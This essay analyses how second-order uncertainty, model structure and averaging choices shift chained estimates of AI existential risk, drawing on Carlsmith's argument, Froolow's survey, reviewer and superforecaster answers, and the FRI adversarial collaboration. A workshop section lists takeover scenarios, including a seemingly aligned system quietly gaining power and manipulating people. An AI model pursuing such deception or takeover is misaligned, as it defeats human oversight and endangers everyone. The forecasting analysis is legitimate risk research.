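Someone who distrusts the single numbers in a risk model can replace each with a range of possible values. This changes the parameters and keeps the same list of steps, but its effect on the result depends on the model's structure. Wider ranges usually pull the typical result towards zero in a catastrophe chain like Carlsmith's and towards certain catastrophe in a survival chain.

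The ranges represent *second-order uncertainty*, a probability distribution over what a probability should be. Modellers often fit it to the spread among experts. If one expert gives a condition a 20 per cent probability and another gives it 90 per cent, the modeller treats those values and everything between them as possible.

### An empty galaxy

The method comes from work on the Fermi paradox. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of a civilisation arising near each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. They tend to enter one best guess for each factor.

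Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that these single guesses create the paradox. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1 and the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then contain 100 civilisations on average, with a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of containing none. They then repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range and multiplied the draws. The galaxy was empty in 21.45 per cent of cases, because a few low draws are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

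The average is 100 civilisations in both calculations. With the ranges, though, the median falls to about nine, and a small share of cases with a thousand civilisations or more keeps the average at 100. Sandberg and colleagues found the same skew when they drew the real factors at random from published estimates. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30 per cent of the products were below one.

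### A headline of 1.6 per cent

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) applies this method to Carlsmith's argument. Froolow is the pen name of the health-economics modeller who wrote it and later modelled the race between AI, alignment research and other disasters. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that wanted its estimates of AI risk challenged. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if somebody invents advanced AI, and said that a figure such as 3 per cent would greatly change its direction.

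Froolow surveyed 42 people from online forums, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginal experts. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's conditions but assumed that advanced AI had already arrived, which removed the first condition. Froolow also added a question about deliberate misuse, so that the total would cover only AI that escapes control.

| Each step assumes the ones above it | All 42 | Experts |
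|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
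| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked directly for the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a person at random for each of the six questions, took that person's answer, and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the products were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty were 50 per cent or higher. The headline figure of 1.6 per cent is the *geometric mean of odds* of all 5,000 products. Calculating it means converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the 5,000 odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back into a probability.

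The products cluster near zero because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent give a product of 1.3 per cent, and even a sixth answer of 100 per cent would not raise it.

As a check, Froolow varied Carlsmith's own numbers by no more than 1 per cent and got almost exactly the original result. So the method doesn't lower the estimate unless people disagree a good deal. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow also discarded the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question. The headline estimate rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent, so a few very low answers had produced much of the reduction.

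Erik Jenner objected in the comments that a catastrophe chain gives a heavily biased result compared with a broader range of models. He guessed that the same survey and analysis would produce far higher figures with a survival chain, and he thought those figures would be just as misleading. If he is right, someone unsure which model to use should arrive at an estimate well above 1.6 per cent.

Froolow agreed that the risk of some kind of AI catastrophe is substantially higher than 1.6 per cent, but replied that the essay covered only loss of control. A different structure might even lower that figure, for instance if it made deliberate misuse easier. Froolow had tested the essay's structure only lightly. Merging steps until four remained made very low results less common but barely changed the headline estimate.

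### The median and the mean

Members of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, who had turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, made each of his six probabilities the median of a distribution and gradually widened all six distributions. The median of the product fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. They called this a paradox, because people don't become safer by knowing less, and traced the fall to using the median as the summary.

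Two conditions are enough to show what happens. Suppose each has a probability of either 90 or 10 per cent, with equal chances, and that the two are independent. There are four equally likely products: 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent. Their median is 9 per cent, but their mean is 25 per cent, exactly what one gets by multiplying 50 by 50. For any two uncertain numbers x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

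Here E stands for the mean, and the *covariance*, cov(x, y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If x and y are independent, the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product is the product of the means, however wide the ranges are. The same holds for six independent conditions. In the MTAIR model the mean fell very slightly, but only because the median of each input was held constant. Holding each input's mean constant instead leaves the mean of the output unchanged.

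The geometric mean of a product, by contrast, always falls when its factors spread out around fixed means. The median usually falls too, but it can be higher than the product's mean if each factor is normally a little above its own mean and on rare occasions far below it.

The probability of a catastrophe is the mean of the distribution of possible risks, not the median. Froolow's example of a house with doubtful wiring shows why. If a careless electrician wired the house, it has a 50 per cent chance of catching fire each year; if not, the chance is 1 per cent. Suppose he wired 18 of the 100 houses in the area. About ten houses will burn each year, including nine that he wired. A buyer who doesn't know who wired a house therefore faces a risk of about 10 per cent, although the median house has a risk of 1 per cent. An insurer who set premiums by the median would collect enough to pay for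 about one fire a year, when about ten occur.

Froolow concluded instead that the house buyer should find out who the electrician was. Someone in a low-risk house needs to do almost nothing, while someone in a high-risk house should sell or rewire. Likewise, Froolow wanted funders to spend much more on learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and thought, based on the survey, that the best place to look was humanity's ability to contain a misbehaving AI. This is sound advice about what to investigate, but it doesn't lower the risk a funder faces before the investigation.

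It is also unclear whether the spread in the survey describes different kinds of world. It shows that the 42 respondents disagree, but not that half of all possible worlds are safe. One reader imagined two respondents who both put a probability at 50 per cent. One thinks the matter depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, while the other thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard and can't tell which. Research could move the second person's estimate a long way and the first person's hardly at all, but both give the same answer in the survey.

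Forecasters have found that the geometric mean of odds works well for pooling several people's overall estimates of the same event. But if the possibilities are mutually exclusive, as with the two electricians, the simple average is correct.

### Why the Fermi paradox is different

Sandberg and colleagues use the same mathematics, and in their case the effect is real. They ask how likely it is that the galaxy is empty. If N is the expected number of civilisations for a given set of factors, that probability is about e^(−N), and the answer is its mean over all the sets:

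P(empty galaxy) = E[e^(−N)]

The mean of N doesn't determine the chance that the galaxy is empty. If N is 100 the galaxy is almost certainly inhabited, and if N is 0.01 it is almost certainly empty, so the chance depends on how often N is small. Wider ranges lower the median and make small values more common, which raises the chance of an empty galaxy. In the simplified example it rises from 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 21.45 per cent while the mean of N doesn't change.

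For AI, the uncertain quantity is already the probability of catastrophe, so the overall risk is its average. A question more like the Fermi paradox would be how likely it is that better information would put the risk below 3 per cent. The answer would depend on the median and the lower end of the distribution, as does Froolow's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world. That claim can be true even if the overall risk is several times higher than 3 per cent.

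### When survival needs every condition

Now take a survival chain of six conditions, each again either 90 or 10 per cent likely, independently of the others. The median probability of survival is 0.07 per cent, so the median risk of catastrophe is 99.93 per cent. If each condition had a probability of exactly 50 per cent, the risk would be 98.4 per cent. Uncertainty therefore raises the median risk here, whereas it lowered it in Carlsmith's chain. The mean risk stays at 98.4 per cent.

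Carlsmith's restatement of his steps as their opposites wouldn't have this effect, because it gives the same total for every draw. The median changes direction only in a real survival chain like Soares's.

### A common cause

Uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged only if the conditions are independent, and Carlsmith accepted that a common factor, such as general institutional incompetence, might link his. Suppose one such factor makes all six probabilities either 90 per cent or 10 per cent, with equal chances. Each probability still averages 50 per cent. The chance that all six conditions hold is 53.1 per cent in the first case and one in a million in the second, which averages 26.6 per cent.

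| Probability of each of six conditions | Catastrophe chain: mean risk | Catastrophe chain: median risk | Survival chain: mean risk | Survival chain: median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 90% or 10%, independently | 1.6% | 0.07% | 98.4% | 99.93% |
| All 90% or all 10% | 26.6% | half near 53%, half near 0% | 73.4% | half near 47%, half near 100% |

The common cause multiplies the risk by 17 in the catastrophe chain and cuts it by a quarter in the survival chain. In both, it makes the six conditions behave more like one. A single condition with a 50 per cent probability gives a risk of 50 per cent in either chain, so the common cause moves both risks towards that figure. By the covariance formula, the mean product of the first two conditions' probabilities is 0.25 if they are independent and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 if they move together. If they moved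 in opposite directions, so that one was 90 per cent whenever the other was 10, it would be 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

Carlsmith's chain can still give the right answer without any ranges, as long as each number is properly conditional on the earlier conditions holding. In the example, the first condition has a probability of 50 per cent. If it holds, the bad case is probably true, so the probabilities of the later conditions should be 82, 89, 90, 90 and 90 per cent, and the product is 26.6 per cent. Soares wanted forecasters to make this adjustment. A simulation that draws the six values independently can't make it, because no draw depends on what the earlier ones imply about the common cause.

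### Taking the 1.6 per cent apart

Froolow's survey answers show how much each of these effects matters in practice, because readers asked for the same data in several forms.

| Treatment of the 42 people's answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, multiplied together | 18.7% |
| Simple mean for each question, multiplied together | 9.7% |
| 5,000 shuffled products, simple mean | 9.65% |
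| 5,000 shuffled products, median | just under 3% |
| 5,000 shuffled products, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, simple mean | 17.3% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The essay's most striking comparison is a fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent. Using simple means in both calculations removes about half of that fall. The two means, 9.7 and 9.65 per cent, are nearly equal, as the formula for independent numbers predicts, and the small difference probably comes from missing answers and random sampling. Froolow admitted that the table with the 18.7 per cent figure changes its averaging method partway through. The rest of the fall, from 9.65 to 1.6 per cent, comes only from the choice of summary for the same 5,000 products.

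Shuffling the answers also has the drawback of breaking up each person's view, and people who were pessimistic about one step were often pessimistic about others. A reader illustrated this with two imaginary experts, one who gives every step 10 per cent and one who gives every step 99 per cent. Over six steps, their totals are one in a million and 94 per cent, which average 47 per cent. But there are 64 ways to pick one expert's answer for each step, and 62 of them mix the answers into a view that neither expert holds. The average over all 64 is 2.6 per cent. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the mean from 9.65 to 17.3 per cent, close to the Future Fund's 15 per cent.

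Froolow accepted that shuffling might roughly halve the result, but thought an error of that size was tolerable in a field where estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why they are correlated. The correlation belongs in the estimate if pessimists have noticed a common cause, but it may not if they are just pessimistic by temperament. Even then, shuffling would replace one person's bias with a mixture of everyone's.

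All seven rows assume that catastrophe requires all six conditions, so none of them tests the structure. If the conditions are independent and each has an average probability of 50 per cent, the risk is 1.6 per cent when all six are required and 98.4 per cent when any one is enough. A common cause raises the risk in the first structure and lowers it in the second. A modeller who wants to allow for a mistake in the structure has to fill in more than one.

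## What reviewers did with a structure they doubted

Two groups of reviewers have given probabilities for Carlsmith's six conditions. Some doubted the list itself, and most of their answers are public, so anyone can check how they handled that doubt.

### Twelve public reviews

Open Philanthropy sought outside reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and twelve reviewers let him publish their comments. Four are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares work or write on AI and its risks. The other two, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, are anonymous. An economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

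Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* warned reviewers that some questions would involve putting rough probabilities on loosely defined claims. Carlsmith wanted only a general sense of what each reviewer thought, and preferred even a rough number to a word like "plausible". A footnote explains these probabilities in terms of bets. If you think an event is less than 10 per cent likely, you would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a particular face than if the event happens.

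Carlsmith collected the answers in a spreadsheet, with a column for each reviewer's overall estimate, which didn't have to be calculated from their answers to the individual steps. The table below compares that estimate with the product of those answers.

| Reviewer | Answers to conditions 1–6 (%) | Product | Own total | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85, then 95 and 95 for the rest in two merged steps | 77% | over 77% | Survival needs several things to go right |
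| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 43.5% | 65% | Useful warnings are unlikely; multi-stage fallacy |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30% | 30% | Should focus on reaching safety; misses some routes |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 11.4% | 12% | Neglects the balance between aligned and misaligned AI, and people handing over power willingly |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9.0% | 9% | Early warnings deserve a variable of their own |
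| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% | Great damage is less likely than Carlsmith thinks |
| Wallace | 10, 80, 30, 95, 75, blank | 1.7% for five steps | 2% | Learning to build such AI may involve learning to understand its goals |
| Anonymous 1 | 90, 50, 80, 10, 90, 70 | 2.3% | 2% | Wants a simpler argument; expects feedback to prevent great damage |
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | Correction is fairly easy, and any remaining misalignment would be subtle |
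| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.4% | 0.4% | Doubts about planning, modules and "objectives" |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99, 50, blank, over 80, far below 1, far below 0.1 | below 0.0005%, whatever fills the blank | below 0.001% | Ignores the link between misuse and misalignment |
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | Doubts instrumental convergence and permanent disempowerment |

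Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and his answers to the third and fifth conditions account for a factor of 32,000. The same six steps can accommodate both estimates.

Kokotajlo answered every question, then gave a total 50% higher than the product of his answers. He explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the steps implied, for reasons connected with the multi-stage fallacy. Soares merged the later steps, and the spreadsheet has only this three-step version, though he also answered all six questions in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

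In Garfinkel's row, the total equals the product of the steps because he calculated it by multiplying them. He later wrote that the result surprised him and that he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent, about five times as much. He thought the number of steps might have pulled the figure down even if catastrophe really does require them all. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this possibility too. Some other reviewers whose totals equal the product may also have calculated them from the steps, in which case the match is no evidence that the steps captured what they believed beforehand.

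Two reviewers each left one condition unanswered. Wallace gave no probability for the sixth, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and his total is roughly the product of his other five answers. Anonymous 2 skipped the third, on the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith suspected that this reviewer had also misread the sixth, because the reviewer's answer, far below 0.1 per cent, implies that permanent disempowerment would almost never be an existential catastrophe.

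Five of the twelve reviewers (Kokotajlo, Nanda, Soares and the two anonymous ones) brought up *warning shots*, accidents bad enough to alert people but small enough to recover from. Carlsmith's list has no step for them, so a reviewer has to include their effect in the fourth and fifth answers. Anonymous 1, who is optimistic about warnings, puts the fourth condition at 10 per cent, while Kokotajlo, who thinks there are many ways not to get a useful one, puts it at 90. The chain's total can reflect either belief, but the chain can't represent a policy that makes early accidents easier to notice. Nanda's request for a separate variable is therefore a structural disagreement, of the second of the three grades described earlier.

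No single revision would have satisfied all the reviewers. Nanda wanted another variable, Anonymous 1 wanted a simpler argument with less detail, and Soares had already cut the list to three.

### The model built on their answers

The MTAIR project's interactive version of Carlsmith's argument includes the reviewers' answers. A user can select any reviewer and see the product of that person's six answers. For a few reviewers the result is "null" because, the project explains, they were "reluctant to accept Carlsmith's proposed decomposition". The project gives the median among the reviewers as 9.15 per cent.

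The spreadsheet has three incomplete rows, so the nulls are presumably Soares, Wallace and Anonymous 2. MTAIR's explanation fits Soares well. It fits Wallace less well, because his listed objections concern timing and how AI systems acquire their goals, and he answered five of the six questions.

The model has a setting for the median of all reviewers, which probably produces the figure of 9.15 per cent by multiplying the median answers to the six questions. Without Soares's merged steps, the medians in the spreadsheet are 70, 80, 57.5, 65, 50 and 85 per cent, and their product is 8.9 per cent. The difference could come from which reviewers MTAIR included, since Carlsmith added Levinstein's review only in July 2023. The figure is almost certainly not the median of the reviewers' totals, which is 3.5 per cent for the nine complete rows.

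| Treatment of the reviewers' answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Median answer to each question, multiplied | 8.9% |
| Nine complete rows, median product | 3.5% |
| Nine complete rows, mean product | 11.2% |
| All twelve reviewers, median of their own totals | 2.8% |
| All twelve reviewers, mean of their own totals | 16.8% |

The last two rows count Soares as 77 per cent. Leaving out the three incomplete rows removes Soares, the most pessimistic reviewer, and two of the more optimistic ones. This raises the median of the reviewers' own totals from 2.8 to 3.5 per cent but lowers the mean from 16.8 to 13.6 per cent. Using the product of Kokotajlo's steps instead of the 65 per cent he believes lowers the mean further, to 11.2 per cent. Adding only Soares back to the remaining nine reviewers would give a median of about 6.3 per cent.

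The optimists who dropped out have little effect on a mean, because 2 per cent and nearly zero are both close to the bottom of the scale, but Soares has a large effect. His absence would therefore matter much more than theirs to a funder who cares about expected loss.

MTAIR also fitted a distribution to the spread of the reviewers' answers to each question. On the resulting curve, about 5 per cent of experts would put the risk above 27 per cent, but three of the twelve, or a quarter, gave totals of 30 per cent or more. The model treats the six distributions as independent, so it mixes different people's answers, as Froolow's shuffling did.

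### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for reviews by superforecasters. From August to October 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, reviewed the report and answered the questions alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and where others joined in. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

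The survey resembled the one the other reviewers completed, with an added question about the multi-stage fallacy. That question asked forecasters whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. The subgroup medians below come from the published individual answers.

| Condition, by 2070 | Carlsmith | AI experts, alone | Non-experts, alone | All 21, alone | Group, May 2023 |
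|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 60% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 89.5% | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 65% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Deployed systems do great damage | 65% | 13.5% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 20% | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
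| Own total | 5% | 0.15% | 0.2 or 0.3% | 0.3% | 1% |

In May 2023 the group was more worried than Carlsmith about the first three conditions and much less worried about the last three. The two subgroups reached similar totals from different estimates of the individual conditions. The AI experts thought alignment more likely to be hard, but they doubted that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage.

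Their widest disagreement was over whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, with estimates of 20 and 95 per cent. Carlsmith regards that question as largely ethical and felt little need to defer to forecasters on it. Some may also have interpreted the wording differently. One AI expert answered 0.1 per cent, which is hard to explain as a forecast. The samples had ten and eleven people, so either group's median could easily have been different.

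For 14 of the 21, the total follows from the steps after rounding. Five gave a total that doesn't:

| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Own total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 10 | 0.0002% | "20% or around 0%" |

The gap for AI expert 4 is a factor of about 700. A forecaster who thought the chain badly biased might give such a total, but AI expert 4 may also have misread a question. The totals from AI experts 4 and 9 are the same as their answers to the fifth condition, and non-expert 10's total of 20 per cent is the same as that forecaster's answer to the sixth. These three may have read a late question as asking for the overall chance of the outcome, rather than the chance given all the earlier conditions. AI expert 4 kept the review private, so outsiders can't check.

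When the forecasters worked alone, the product of the six medians was 0.9 per cent, three times their median total. In May 2023 the product was 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the median total of 1 per cent. The second gap does not show that forecasters were correcting for the multi-stage fallacy, because a median of products and a product of medians can differ even when every forecaster multiplies correctly, and in the first phase the difference went the other way.

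Good Judgment also asked directly about the chance of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level ability across most tasks, exists by 2070. The group gave a 6 per cent chance that humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it loses control of AGI. Its answers to Carlsmith's conditions imply only 0.26 per cent once somebody can build APS systems, or 1.25 per cent if one divides the total of 1 per cent by the 80 per cent for the first condition.

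The direct answer is therefore between 5 and 23 times higher, but the questions differ in more than the breakdown into steps. The direct question allows 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen and covers any loss of control, without requiring a trillion dollars of damage first. The forecasters also gave AGI by 2070 only a 40 per cent chance, half the probability they gave APS systems, so they probably had a more capable and dangerous machine in mind. The breakdown may explain part of the gap, but nobody can work out how much from these answers.

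Two forecasters did not answer the form as written, so the people handling the data had to interpret their responses. AI expert 10 gave two sets of forecasts, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them into a single row. That row doesn't show the forecaster's disagreement with the wording, and the averaged probabilities no longer multiply to the averaged total.

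The data Good Judgment first sent Carlsmith had 0.01 per cent for non-expert 8 on several questions. Carlsmith thought these entries didn't fit the written review, and replaced one with "no answer" and others with phrases such as "well below .5%". Recording an abstention as a tiny number makes a reviewer who declined the question look extremely optimistic.

### A workshop on the steps themselves

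In 2023 MTAIR discussed the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The fellows could criticise the steps without filling them in. MTAIR published their main points without votes or numbers, so the points help find faults in the structure but don't show how many people would agree with them.

The fourth condition, a trillion dollars of damage, seemed to them an unnatural stage. They had imagined several kinds of takeover:

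- People delegate a great deal of power to a system that only appears aligned, and it gains resources legally.
- Automated systems gradually come to run things and then fail together.
- A system becomes far more capable very quickly and takes over before anyone can respond.
- A system takes control quietly, mostly through manipulation and economic pressure.

A quiet takeover might never cause a trillion dollars of visible damage, in which case it would fall outside Carlsmith's chain of premises. The fellows also asked whether money spent on defence counts towards the trillion.

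The reviewers had more trouble with the third condition. They took it to mean that at least one misaligned APS system exists and that any given system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. But careful developers might still have aligned systems while reckless competitors have misaligned ones. Several suggested splitting the condition into one question about how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also wanted the model to show how detecting misalignment would affect the decision to deploy.

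Without a split, whoever answers the fourth question has to picture several different worlds and average over them. The worlds in this table follow the workshop's discussion, but the numbers are invented:

| World in which conditions 1–3 hold | Share of such worlds | Chance of great damage | Share of damaged worlds | Chance of disempowerment after the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems already help with defence | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
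| Early warnings lead to a strong response | 20% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| One system improves too fast for any response | 10% | 100% | 17% | 95% |
| Slow progress, but every system is misaligned | 40% | 90% | 62% | 60% |
| All four together | 100% | 58% | 100% | 56% |

The correct answers to the fourth and fifth questions are 58 and 56 per cent. Somebody who kept the original shares when answering the fifth would say 38.5 per cent, because they would still count the defended worlds as half of the total after most of them had escaped damage. The two answers that Carlsmith's form requires combine eleven judgements, made up of eight chances and three shares (the fourth share follows from the others). The workshop complained that people find this very hard to do in their heads, and the complaint applies even to someone who accepts every step.

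The fellows also found "advanced capability" too vague and wanted to break it into measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which skills arrive could matter. If AI systems understand their strategic situation before they can plan well, their early attempts at manipulation might be clumsy enough to serve as a warning. If dangerous technical skill comes first, a system with little understanding of the world might still design and release a biological weapon. Carlsmith's chain doesn't account for this order, because his definition of an APS system requires all three properties together.

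The reviewers thought the chain was biased towards optimism, but they advised against simply replacing it with one in which survival requires every condition to hold, because that would be biased towards pessimism.

### Sorting the responses

An expert who doubts a structure can do several things with it. The public record allows a count of most of them.

| Response | Twelve reviewers | 21 superforecasters |
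|---|---|---|
| Complied: answered every step and gave a total that follows | 8 | 14 |
| Answered every step but gave a total that doesn't follow | 1 (Kokotajlo) | 5 |
| Merged steps | 1 (Soares) | 0 |
| Abstained from at least one step | 2 (Wallace, Anonymous 2) | 1 |
| Gave two sets of answers, which Carlsmith averaged | 0 | 1 |

The table doesn't list anyone as having entered probabilities they didn't believe to make the product come out right, but anyone who did so would appear in the first row. An honest expert may also notice that the product looks wrong, reconsider a step and change its probability. Carlsmith did something like this when he tried to keep his three-step and six-step versions consistent. Readers can't tell the two apart unless the expert describes what happened.

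A reviewer could give any of the responses in the table and also object in writing. At least six of the twelve reviewers criticised the breakdown in writing: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Nanda, Soares and the two anonymous reviewers. Four of the six still answered every question. Lifland, Nanda and Anonymous 1 also gave totals that follow from their steps, so someone who saw only their numbers would group them with the reviewers who accepted the structure.

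## Does a fixed structure hide the real disagreement?

Someone who distrusts expert-filled models could build a general charge on reviewers whose numbers hid their objections. It has five steps:

1. Experts hold different structures.
2. The form has room only for numbers.
3. Experts whose structure differs from the form's either fit their views to it or drop out.
4. Whoever combines the answers discards what did not fit.
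5. The reported spread therefore misstates the dispute.

Evidence can support or undermine the first four steps. The fifth also depends on what the report is for, because a report can misstate the size of a disagreement, its cause, or both. In the earlier invented example, experts A and B both put the risk at 10 per cent, but A's questionnaire would have produced estimates of 10 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B.

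### Chains that run in opposite directions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). FRI then ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work out together what evidence would change their minds.

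*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a debate in April and May 2023 between 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants (AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field). FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

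Both sides learned to summarise the opposing arguments well, but their forecasts hardly changed. The median skeptic's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's went from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to new attention from policymakers and the public rather than to the debate. Participants in such exercises often fail to converge, so this result doesn't prove that some disagreement stayed hidden. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration, about 34 per cent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

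The participants described a difference in structure. One of them, under the alias Teshi, explained that skeptics multiply the probabilities of the events that must happen for humans to go extinct, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the events that must happen for humans to survive. These are the catastrophe chain and the survival chain from the exchange between Carlsmith and Soares. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other side was about the length of the chain to extinction.

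That supports the first step of the charge, though someone who thinks in survival chains can still answer Carlsmith's questions, as Soares did. The answers about economic growth are harder to fit into a chain. FRI asked how each participant's estimate of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said their estimate would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would not change. The concerned group was also split, with five expecting a higher risk and six a lower one. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

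Suppose a modeller makes rapid growth a step in a catastrophe chain. An imaginary forecaster gives rapid growth a 40 per cent chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent with it and 26.7 per cent without it. The forecaster's total risk is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.267, or 20 per cent. The chain returns only the first product, 4 per cent, because it treats a world without rapid growth as safe, though the forecaster thinks that world is more dangerous. Asking for the risk in both cases would be enough to represent all 22 participants, so this is a disagreement of the second grade, a missing branch.

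Another question was about two separate events before 2030 in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. In the concerned group, one person put the chance of extinction at 90 per cent if this happened, and another put it at 6 per cent, presumably expecting the disasters to make people take the risk more seriously. In Carlsmith's chain, great damage can only raise the risk, because once the first three conditions hold, the risk is 38 per cent if the fourth, great damage, comes true and zero if it doesn't.

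Answers to the same question also give some reason to doubt that a fixed structure hides the real disagreement. The concerned group treated such deaths as one of the most alarming signs when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but when they spent an hour, their median estimate given the deaths was 17 per cent, lower than the 28.4 per cent they had started from. Some experts may not have had a settled structure that a form could hide, and may have worked one out as they answered.

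### The outcome as part of the structure

FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that leaves the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control in which most people survive doesn't count, though it would meet Carlsmith's fifth condition. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to fall outside this definition. Someone who saw only the lower number might think this person had become less worried.

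FRI also asked about other outcomes and longer periods, so the same 22 people produced several versions of the dispute:

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of several severe outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
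| Any of the same severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The severe outcomes include extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The two groups seem to disagree widely in the first row. In the last row they nearly agree, except that the skeptics expect most of the trouble after 2100. Neither row is wrong, but a report with only one of them would mislead readers about the other. Some of what the skeptics expected had no row, such as humans and AI gradually merging in a way that the questions didn't cover.

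### Disputes about causes

The FRI study covers 22 people, while *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the source of the dispute in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show with many guests from AI research. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements about AI into five types of premise (definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations), and a third merged the results. The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, found 7,526 contradictory pairs, and picked out the *root* disputes, those that did not depend on another dispute in the same pair.

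| Type of premise | Share of root disputes | Share expected from how often guests use it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The guests therefore disagree mostly about how things work and what will happen, and much less about what is true today or what would be good.

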